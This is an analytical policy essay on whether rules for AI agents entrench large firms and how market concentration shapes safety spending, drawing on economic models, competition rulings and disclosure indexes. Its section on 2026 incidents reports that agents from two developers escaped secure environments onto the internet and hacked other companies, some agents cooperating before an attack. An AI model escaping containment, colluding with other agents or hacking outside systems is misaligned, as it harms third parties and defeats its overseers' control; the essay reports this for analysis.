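Competition advocates worry most about control of distribution. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, devoted *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) to personal agents, which act for consumers across shopping, messages and other daily tasks. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), the institute's George Colville argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products people already use and steer those users towards the agents. He counts 29 such products at Google and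 18 at Microsoft. If one or two agents came to handle most purchases, their owners could charge merchants high commissions or favour advertisers.

Having many connected products gives a firm an opportunity to gain market share, but firms have not always gained it. Google's share of business API spending fell from 21% to 9% in the year to September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders without owning a phone system or an office suite, as the Autorité points out. Distribution probably did help Google among consumers, but Google was the challenger in that market, and its growth made the assistant market less concentrated. Colville is concerned about a later stage, when the challenger could become the leader and would still control the phone.

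All respondents to the Autorité's consultation stressed the importance of access to users. Several also said that an agent built into a software suite gets simpler and deeper access to documents and calendars than an outside agent, even when the suite's owner offers outside agents a technical connection. European authorities have begun to intervene. In June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) describes a decision of 16 July that requires Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

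Safety can become part of these disputes. When Amazon sued over Comet, the start-up Perplexity's AI browser, it argued that the browser put users' data at risk. In a January 2026 newsletter, the Open Markets Institute proposed that a neutral body set security standards for agents, so that platforms could not use safety as a pretext for excluding them. Bologa responds to general suspicion of companies' motives by arguing that a commercial interest does not make a security objection false. Both points are sound, and together they show that compliance costs are not the only route to entrenchment. A start-up could pay for every control the law requires and still lose its market because a platform owner judged its agent unsafe.

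Users' data and the difficulty of switching also favour established agents, though less clearly. A widely used agent generates more feedback for its provider to learn from, and it stores what a customer has told it. Companies that switch have to retrain staff, reconnect their systems and sometimes wait for a multi-year contract to end. But many people and businesses use several agents at once, and Anthropic and Google now offer tools that import what another assistant has stored about a user. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT does not become more useful to a person just because a friend joins. For agents sold to businesses, the most valuable data often belong to the customer, and a newcomer can use them as soon as the customer agrees.

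The Autorité also lists regulation among the obstacles. Several respondents told it that compliance costs were high, and it agrees that large firms can absorb them more easily. Its opinion does not quantify these costs or rank compliance against the other obstacles.

### Why today's shares cannot show what the rules did

The HHI for the model API market rose by roughly 1,200 points in the year to September 2026, when none of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied. A similar rise by 2029, from about 4,070 in 2026 to 5,300, would therefore not be enough to show that the duties caused it. Nor would a continued fall in concentration in the assistant market show that the rules did no harm, since concentration might have fallen faster without them.

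A better test would use the AI Act's distinction between high-risk agents, such as those that rank job applicants, and agents that usually aren't high-risk, such as those that handle refunds. One could compare how the number of new vendors changes for each kind in the EU and in the United States. The following figures are invented and assume that the law takes effect in December 2027.

| Change in new vendors per year | Recruitment agents | Refund agents | Difference |
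|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −30% | −10% | −20 points |
| United States | −15% | −5% | −10 points |

The first comparison removes whatever affects all agents in Europe, such as a shortage of investment. The second removes whatever affects recruitment agents everywhere, such as a slump in hiring. The remaining fall of 10 percentage points is the estimated effect of the high-risk rules. A naive before-and-after count would have put the effect at 30%.

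Several things could distort this test. American vendors that sell in Europe may adopt the EU's requirements for all their customers, as many websites did under the GDPR, which would make the estimate too small. Vendors may hurry to launch before the deadline to benefit from the exemption for systems already on sale, which would exaggerate the later drop. Others may redesign their products to stay out of the high-risk category. Researchers can allow for some of this if they start tracking the number of vendors, investment and the sales of young firms well before the rules apply.

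They would also have to allow for a possible end to the boom. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments data from the US company Ramp and finds that businesses' AI spending rose by 1.65% in October 2026, an annual rate of about 22%. Menlo's estimate of global spending, by contrast, had increased more than fivefold since 2025. One month of one company's data is weak evidence of a slowdown. But in the free-entry model, growth in demand offsets higher fixed costs, so a slowdown that coincided with the new duties could easily be mistaken for their effect.

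### What start-ups say

On 3 June 2026 Axios held a roundtable with start-up founders in New York and reported that they feared new AI rules would entrench big technology companies. Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. John Dearie of the Center for American Entrepreneurship called a patchwork of 50 state standards confusing and dangerous. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, said he saw many attempts to use regulation to raise the barrier to entry.

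The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for what it calls "little tech", sponsored the event, and its adviser Cameron Onumah gave the opening remarks. A sponsor with that aim is unlikely to invite many founders who find compliance easy, and the founders themselves have an obvious interest in lighter rules. They may still be right, since they know their own costs better than anyone else does, but Axios's account includes no figures for those costs and no example of a company that closed or stayed out of a market.

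Their complaints also only partly concerned the kind of rule at issue here. Schwartz spoke about privacy laws and Dearie about differences between states. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted start-ups to have access to new frontier models before the public, because they would fall behind if only the largest companies had early access. None of the reported remarks concerned logging, human approval or a duty to be able to stop an agent. Dearie's objection would apply to a light rule in each of 50 states, but not to a single national rule with strict runtime controls.

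Survey evidence on this question is thin. The consultation behind the French opinion drew around 40 contributions, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary. Respondents chose to take part, and the Autorité also heard Google and OpenAI, so "several respondents" can't be converted into a percentage of start-ups. Menlo surveyed buyers about their spending, and KPMG surveyed leaders of large enterprises about what they required of agents. Neither survey measured what runtime controls cost start-ups. The GAO's survey of small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley was more useful, despite its low response rate, because the GAO asked about fees the companies had already paid. An equivalent survey of agent providers will be possible only once some of them have gone through the AI Act's requirements.

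### What critics and researchers say

Nick Gillespie argues in *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (*Reason*, 2026) that large companies support regulation for selfish reasons. He quotes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who said in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, but that this might be harder "for a smaller company getting started". *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation of business, so its hostility to AI rules is unsurprising. Zuckerberg's remark is stronger evidence, because the head of a dominant company had little to gain from making it. It shows that at least one such company understood the advantage, but not that this was why Facebook supported regulation, and it concerned social media rather than AI.

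Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that drew similar suspicions. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of internal controls and independent audits for advanced AI systems, and left open whether these promises would become law. Chen reports that critics called the accord a moat, but names none of them, and the outlet, Auton AI News, is not a strong source. The worry is still reasonable. Independent testing seems to have been the expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley's Section 404, and a laboratory with 40 employees would find it harder to pay for than Google would. A coalition of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress for safety and transparency rules that do not protect the leading companies from competition, so they evidently think such rules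 are possible.

Academic critics are concerned with who writes the rules. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed article by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón. They compare the AI Act with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, and argue that large companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules. Model providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that follow neither the code nor an official standard have to prove compliance another way. Companies that signed the code also sit on a task force about how to apply it, which the EU's AI Office chairs.

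Oleart and Flores Moleón are more disinterested than most participants in this debate because they have no product to sell. But their evidence consists of policy documents, which can show who took part in making the rules but not who gained customers. The Commission replies that independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly 1,000 participants. The much smaller French company Mistral AI signed it too. And because the code applies to models, its effect on agent start-ups is indirect. The argument would apply more directly to the technical standards on logging and human oversight, because a company that helps draft those can make sure its existing product meets them. The Autorité has a similar concern about the standards that let agents shop and pay, two of which come from groups led by Google and OpenAI.

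### The large developers' case

Large developers say they want rules because improvised government controls are worse. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models for several weeks and managed the release of a new OpenAI model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies called these controls more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives have a commercial interest in predictable rules, but it differs from the interest in blocking rivals that Stigler's theory of regulation leads critics to suspect. A company that has just lost foreign customers because of a government order has reason to want a written procedure even if it has no rivals.

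The developers also appeal to safety. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed. A slowdown would be more likely to preserve today's ranking if it applied equally to all developers, because one that covered only the most advanced could let the others catch up.

The developers' specific demands are better evidence of their motives than their general support for rules. According to Chen, the major AI firms want liability rules that hold deployers, rather than model developers, responsible for harm. Such rules would protect the large developers and leave more of the risk with the often smaller firms that build on their models or use the resulting agents. Meta has led the argument for exempting open-source models from the strictest requirements, which would also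 benefit start-ups that build agents on free models. Chen adds that neither the White House accord nor current legislative drafts appear to adjust requirements to company size, and that the major laboratories have not said publicly how the proposed standards would affect smaller entrants.

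## What a more concentrated market would do to safety investment

Even if rules on AI agents leave the market to fewer firms, as critics predict, the public could still gain if those firms built safer agents. If the agents were less safe, the public would lose both competition and safety. The outcome depends on safety investment, meaning the money and effort a firm spends on making its agents fail less often or less badly. This does not include spending on proof of compliance, such as certificates or audit files, and a firm can spend a lot on one and very little on the other.

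### What a firm loses when its agent fails

The argument that large firms would invest more in safety is partly that they have more to lose. A start-up with €200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, even if its agent does €5 million of damage. A large company would have to pay the full amount and might also lose years of future profit. Large firms also gain more from the same research because their agents take more actions. A €1 million project that prevents €0.001 of losses per action pays for itself within a year at a firm whose agents take a billion actions a year, but saves only €10,000 a year at a firm whose agents take ten million. Finally, the argument assumes that a firm with few rivals can delay a release until it has finished testing.

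Each of these arguments can be challenged. Small firms can buy safety research in the form of a better model or a shared toolkit, which weakens the argument from scale. Three firms may compete as intensely as thirty. A large firm has more to lose from a failure only if it bears the consequences.

Supporters of competition build on that last objection. They argue that customers notice when an agent is unsafe and can move to a safer one, and that losing them costs the provider more than preventing the failure would have. A firm whose customers cannot leave keeps their money whether or not its agent is safe. But competition does not help if customers cannot judge safety, or if the harm falls on somebody else. It can even reward carelessness, as in the entry model of *Safety vs. Performance*, where newcomers enter the market by being less safe.

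Both cases depend on how much revenue a firm would lose after a failure. If a failure drives away 20% of a start-up's 1,000 customers, each worth €1,000 a year, the start-up loses €200,000 a year. An entrenched firm with 10,000 such customers loses the same amount if only 2% leave. Concentration gives a firm more customers to lose but reduces the proportion who will leave, so we cannot work out by logic alone which firm will spend more on safety.

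### One model provider and several competing firms

Tsoy works out what profit-seeking firms would spend on safety when they all build products on the same AI model. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model's provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot, and finally decides how much to sell. Agency $i$'s cost per sale is

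$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents, such as fines and a damaged reputation. The provider trains the model on $n$ safety examples and the agency adds $k_i$ of its own. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly training reduces the cost of accidents. If $\beta$ is 0.5, four times as much effective training halves that cost.

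Each agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The resulting target for effective training, including the provider's contribution, is

$$K = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of an example and $A$ is the profit an agency loses for each unit by which its cost per sale rises. Competition makes $A$ larger than it would be for the agencies as a group. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The agencies therefore do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit.

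The table applies Tsoy's formulas to moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with $\beta$ also at 0.5. It sets the level two competing firms would choose at 100.

| Firms | Training level each firm chooses | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that is best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 120 |
| 5 | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| 10 | 58 | 23 | 56 |

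Five competing firms choose a safety level 76% above the one that maximises their joint profit. This is still slightly below the best level for firms and customers together, and even that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

Adding competitors also does not necessarily make products safer. Each firm's safety investment falls from 100 with two firms to 58 with ten, because a firm with fewer sales gains less from each improvement. Accidents then cost 31% more per sale with ten firms than with two. Tsoy's result compares competing firms with firms that coordinate their spending, not a market of ten with a market of two.

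The provider, by contrast, has more incentive to train as the number of firms grows, because each one pays for access to the same training. In Tsoy's results, the total level of training falls as the first few competitors join, then rises once there are enough for the provider to do all the training itself. A rule that halved the number of agent firms could therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how many there were at the start.

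The provider may still spend too little, because it pays for all its training but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it can bargain for half of what the model is worth to each firm, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the firms pay a flat subscription. If the firms also do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates with it separately.

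These results concern ordinary errors that become rarer with training, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. They also assume that the firms are identical, so the main model contains no incumbent. In an appendix with unequal firms, the formula implies that a firm with twice the sales aims for about 59% more training when $\beta$ is 0.5. Its product is safer and it needs less training per sale, much as the argument from scale predicts.

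The main model also has only one provider. According to another appendix, competition between providers would lower access fees but leave safety training unchanged, as long as something makes switching difficult. If so, the heavy concentration among model providers would hardly matter for safety. That conclusion is hard to accept because it depends on firms choosing their provider before anyone invests, so a provider cannot win customers by being safer.

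Another limit is that Tsoy's equations fit the training of a model better than the supervision of an agent. They assume that extra training never makes the model less useful, whereas runtime controls block some legitimate work and each human review costs money.

### When a large firm leaves the work to a small one

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist then adds its own investment. If a rule sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the developer can invest less, because the specialist has to make up the difference.

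In their simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 with no rule, but only 0.49 when the specialist faces a floor of 0.49. If the two firms split revenue equally, the floor leads the developer to stop investing in safety. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.188 to 0.005. Safety falls only slightly, but the specialist now spends almost all its revenue on work that the developer used to share. Floors on both firms avoid this, and in one example they double the level of safety and leave both firms better off.

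In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces anyone's investment. The order of moves probably explains part of the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, so if it invests too little, its AI model is worth less to the firms and they pay less for it. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix the split before the investment is made. A start-up that accepts a large provider's standard terms seems closer to the situation Laufer and colleagues describe, although a provider that updates its AI models every few months also has to keep its customers.

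The same difference in size affects liability, which the major AI firms want deployers to bear. In Tsoy's model, moving a given liability between the provider and the firms that pay for access changes only the access fee, because whoever carries the risk charges for it. This result holds only if everyone can pay. If a start-up with €200,000 is liable for a €5 million accident, most of the incentive to prevent the accident disappears.

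### Proof of safety without the safety

Customers who cannot leave also have less reason to check what they are getting. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a deployer monitors its vendor's AI because evidence of harm helps it get compensation or make a credible threat to leave. The model divides the value of that evidence by $1+s$, where $s$ is the cost of switching. In their worked example, lowering $s$ alone from 9 to 1 raises the deployer's monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and the vendor's effort to prevent harm from 0.23 to 0.33. That effort is still only a little over half the best level for society.

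The vendor's visible compliance is the same whether or not its customers are locked in, because any openness beyond what they require would only make its failures easier to prove. Someone who judged the market by its certificates would therefore miss the decline in the vendor's real effort as customers became locked in.

This model has a single vendor, so it describes lock-in rather than market concentration, and its numbers are illustrative. Even a small vendor can lock in its customers. But customers in an entrenched market also have few good alternatives, so the model gives a reason to expect plenty of paperwork and little improvement in safety in such a market.

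Spending on proving compliance can also crowd out spending on safety, especially at small firms. A start-up with €400,000 for both has only €100,000 left for safety after a €300,000 compliance programme. The two kinds of spending overlap, since a log kept for an auditor also helps an engineer find out why an agent paid the wrong person, but reformatting that log for a second regulator doesn't make the agent safer.

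### Does a smaller field slow the race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model the pressure to rush. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The teams also have a degree of enmity $e$. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of the $n$ teams chooses

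$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1, five teams have an 80% chance of ending in disaster and two teams have a 50% chance. Reducing the number of competitors helps, but so does reducing the enmity between them. If $e$ is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With $\mu$ at 6 and $e$ at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

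The model supports the idea that fewer rivals means less haste, at least among the developers of the most powerful models, but it has little bearing on most agent start-ups. A company that rents a model to process refunds is not trying to build the first very powerful AI, so driving it out of business does not change $n$. The market for refund agents also has no single winner.

There are already few leading developers, and they still seem to feel competitive pressure. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models come close to danger limits, and that some of them cite what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative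 in place. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has a stake in the matter. Still, it is hard to reconcile four large companies retreating from their pledges with the claim that size gives a firm the freedom to wait.

### Garages and banks

Older industries offer data on competition and safety, and the findings conflict. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Private garages carry out these tests, and a driver whose car fails can go to another garage for the next test. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages also appeared to use leniency to get established.

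Competition had this effect because drivers wanted a pass and other people breathed the exhaust. The state also limited what garages could charge, so they could compete less on price. The effect of competition on agents should likewise depend on who suffers when they fail. A shop whose agent pays refunds to fraudsters loses its own money and will look for a better agent. An employer whose recruitment agent unfairly rejects good applicants may never find out, and may prefer whichever agent asks for the fewest human reviews. Competition should therefore improve the safety of refund agents more than that of recruitment agents, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. The closest match to the garages, though, would be auditors who compete to certify agents and whose customers want to pass.

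The best-known evidence in favour of market power comes from banking. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that a bank with valuable future profits avoids gambling because failure would destroy them. Suppose a risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning a bank an extra €10 million and a 10% chance of ruining it. The expected gain is €9 million. If the bank's future profits are worth €200 million, the expected loss is €20 million and the bank will decline. If competition has cut those profits to €50 million, the expected loss falls to €5 million and the bank will take the gamble.

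Keeley found that US banks with more market power, as measured by the market value of their assets relative to their book value, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. This measure of market power is indirect, since investors may also value a bank highly because it is well run.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that the effect can reverse when borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with market power charges higher interest. Its borrowers then keep less of a modest profit, so they turn to riskier projects that might pay much more, and more of them default. A market with fewer banks can therefore have more bank failures. Similarly, if a dominant model provider raised its fees, the firms that build agents on its model might save money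 by employing fewer human reviewers.

Keeley's argument applies to AI developers only if a serious failure would cost them their future profits. A failed bank loses its business, but a developer whose agent does harm usually keeps selling. Strict liability or a mass departure of customers would strengthen the comparison, while customer lock-in weakens it.

### What developers disclose

Direct evidence on agents consists mostly of what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as evaluations, third-party tests and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

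The fullest reports came from the large AI companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the start-up Manus had information in one each. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

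These findings seem to favour large firms, but the index is a poor test of the effect of size. An agent qualified only if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups. These criteria ruled out most small providers. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, which many start-ups make.

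Size does not explain the differences among the included agents very well either. Agents sold as business software were missing the most safety information, 66% compared with 44% for chat assistants. That group includes products from IBM, SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow, all large companies. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists several compliance certifications for its Breeze agents and mentions an outside security test, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Across the whole index, ten agents had no documented safety framework, while only five had no documented compliance standard. Established software companies evidently know how to supply proof of compliance, and their customers ask for it.

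Disclosure is also an imperfect sign of safety. The researchers recorded public information and did not test the agents, so a careful company that publishes little would look bad. A small firm may have run good tests but lack the staff to write them up.

Comparisons among model developers are similarly mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mistral, China's DeepSeek and xAI failed. Mistral is much smaller than the leaders, but xAI belongs to one of the best-funded groups in the industry. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as risk assessment, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

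*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of two models held and those of the other two did not. Very large developers had made all four, so a company can have the money for strong safeguards and still not build them.

A company's size may affect its safety work indirectly, by limiting which models it can afford. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. A start-up that chose an open-weight model for its low price would have to make up the difference with its own controls, so the cheapest way into the market may also need the most safety work.

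### The incidents of 2026

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, got onto the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents communicated and cooperated with each other before attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

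Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, so these incidents are a reason not to treat good disclosure or a large safety budget as a guarantee of safety. They do not show that small firms are safer, because large developers run far more agents and run their most capable models before anyone else has access. Suppose large developers had four such incidents in a million test runs, and all small firms together made 10,000 runs. If small firms were exactly as careful, we would expect them to have 0.04 incidents, so we could conclude nothing from a record of zero.

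Reporting is also uneven. If a large developer's agent breaks into a system, its security staff may notice and journalists will ask about it. A small firm's agent could do the same without anyone tracing it back to the firm. But a start-up that rents a finished model to handle refunds has no need to test how well the model can hack, so it may avoid this danger entirely.

A fair comparison of large and small firms would measure incidents per million actions, among agents that do similar work, at firms with the same duty to report. The AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk systems could eventually supply the number of incidents, but researchers would still need the firms' logs to count the actions.

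## How rules can protect safety without shutting out small firms

Legislators have to decide how to treat small firms before anyone knows whether small firms' agents do more harm per action than large firms' agents. They usually set a size threshold, so that a rule, or a stricter version of it, applies only to firms above a certain revenue, headcount or amount of computing power. A threshold spares small firms the fixed cost of compliance, which would be a larger share of their revenue than of a big firm's, but it also gives firms just below it a reason not to grow.

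### Firms that stop at the line

Small US companies are exempt from parts of Section 404, the duty to prove that accounting controls work. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies tried to stay under the $75 million threshold for the exemption. Compared with similar companies, they invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and left fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would have helped keep their share prices down.

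In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a cluster of firms just below that size and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

A cluster of this kind reveals what a rule costs because firms give up profit to avoid it. Take a hypothetical rule that applies above €10 million in revenue. If there would normally be 100 firms for every extra €1 million of revenue, and 200 more firms than expected sit just below the line, then firms that would have grown to as much as €12 million have stopped at €10 million. The largest of them must be almost indifferent between stopping and growing, so the profit it gives up is about equal to the cost of the rule. If profit falls with the square of the distance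 from a firm's ideal size, that cost is

$$F = k\left(\frac{B}{h}\right)^2$$

where $B$ is the number of extra firms below the line, $h$ is the normal number per €1 million of revenue, and $k$ measures how quickly profit falls. With $k$ at €20,000, the rule costs about €80,000 a year. The 200 firms together give up about €5.3 million a year in profit to avoid it, and nobody is any safer for that.

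Ewens, Xiao and Xu applied the same logic to several thresholds in US securities law. They estimated that the disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value, but concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. A visible cluster, though good evidence that a rule is expensive, is therefore much weaker evidence that the rule has reshaped a market.

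Some of the firms clustered just under a staff limit may also have grown and hidden it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared French tax records with payroll records and found that many firms under-reported their staff, so the French figures probably overstate how much hiring the laws prevented. A company that sells agents can stay under a staff limit more easily by using its own agents instead of hiring, so headcount is a poor measure of how much it does.

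Legislators can make a size threshold less abrupt. Since 2020, France has applied many of its size-based duties only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. This gives a growing firm time to prepare, but it also lets a fast-growing one become quite large before the duties apply.

### The EU's line at 750 staff

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended some relief to "small mid-caps". According to its recitals, firms that outgrow the legal definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise suddenly face the rules for large companies, though they still have similar trouble with paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. A software company with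 few physical assets could therefore qualify with 300 staff and €400 million in turnover.

These firms get simpler templates for technical documentation, a quality management system in proportion to their size, priority access to regulators' test environments, and lower caps on fines. For breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a smaller firm's is whichever is lower. A firm that outgrows the size limit therefore still faces a sudden rise in its maximum fine, but a higher limit makes that rise smaller. Under the old limit of €50 million in turnover, the maximum could rise from €1.5 million to €15 million. At €150 million, it rises from €4.5 million to €15 million, and the larger firm is better able to bear the increase.

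The extension also reaches firms with about 500 employees, which in Trebbi and colleagues' data spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance.

The relief mostly concerns how a firm proves compliance. Providers and deployers must still meet the duties on logging and human oversight, so people affected by a high-risk agent lose little protection. For the same reason, ACT (2026), a trade group for small developers, complains that the substantive burden remains. It cites official assessments that put compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, and adds that the new deadline doesn't change that figure. ACT lobbied for the relief and has reason to stress what is missing, but it is right about the deadline, and the delay will help only if somebody uses the time to make compliance cheaper.

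### Revenue and computing power in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable AI models with laws that combine a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a "frontier model" is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and that the strictest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

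| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | All developers of frontier models, with stricter duties above $500 million | Transparency reports; published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million | Similar, with a state oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Uses the same definitions | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 |

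In practice these laws reach a handful of companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples. A start-up that rents a model for its refund agent falls outside all three laws because it has not trained a frontier model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

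In response to opposition, SB 53's sponsors raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A higher threshold distorts growth less, because a $5 million compliance programme is 1% of revenue at $500 million and 5% at $100 million. But it also leaves out a developer with $400 million in revenue, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger developer's. California still requires that developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, while New York's law does not cover it at all.

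Start-ups are exempt from these laws but may still be affected by them. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobbying group Engine, argues that rules for the largest models also affect the companies that build on them. A model provider could pass on its compliance costs through higher prices or stricter terms. However, a cost spread over thousands of customers is small for each and rises with use, so it is a much smaller barrier than the fixed cost of a compliance programme at every start-up would be.

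### Is $10^{26}$ still the frontier?

A great advantage of using computing power as a legal threshold is that developers can calculate it before training begins. California's law, as quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the state's yearly review of the definitions to consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, whether it is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

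The advantage matters little if computing power no longer indicates what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than $10^{26}$ operations (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Commenters there also pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

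California's law still covers Anthropic despite the statement, because training a single model above the law's threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so it would not require one for the Claude models below the threshold. A rival that matched those models but had never trained one above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

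The gap will widen if training keeps becoming more efficient. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today could be matched with $10^{25}$ in about four and a half years.

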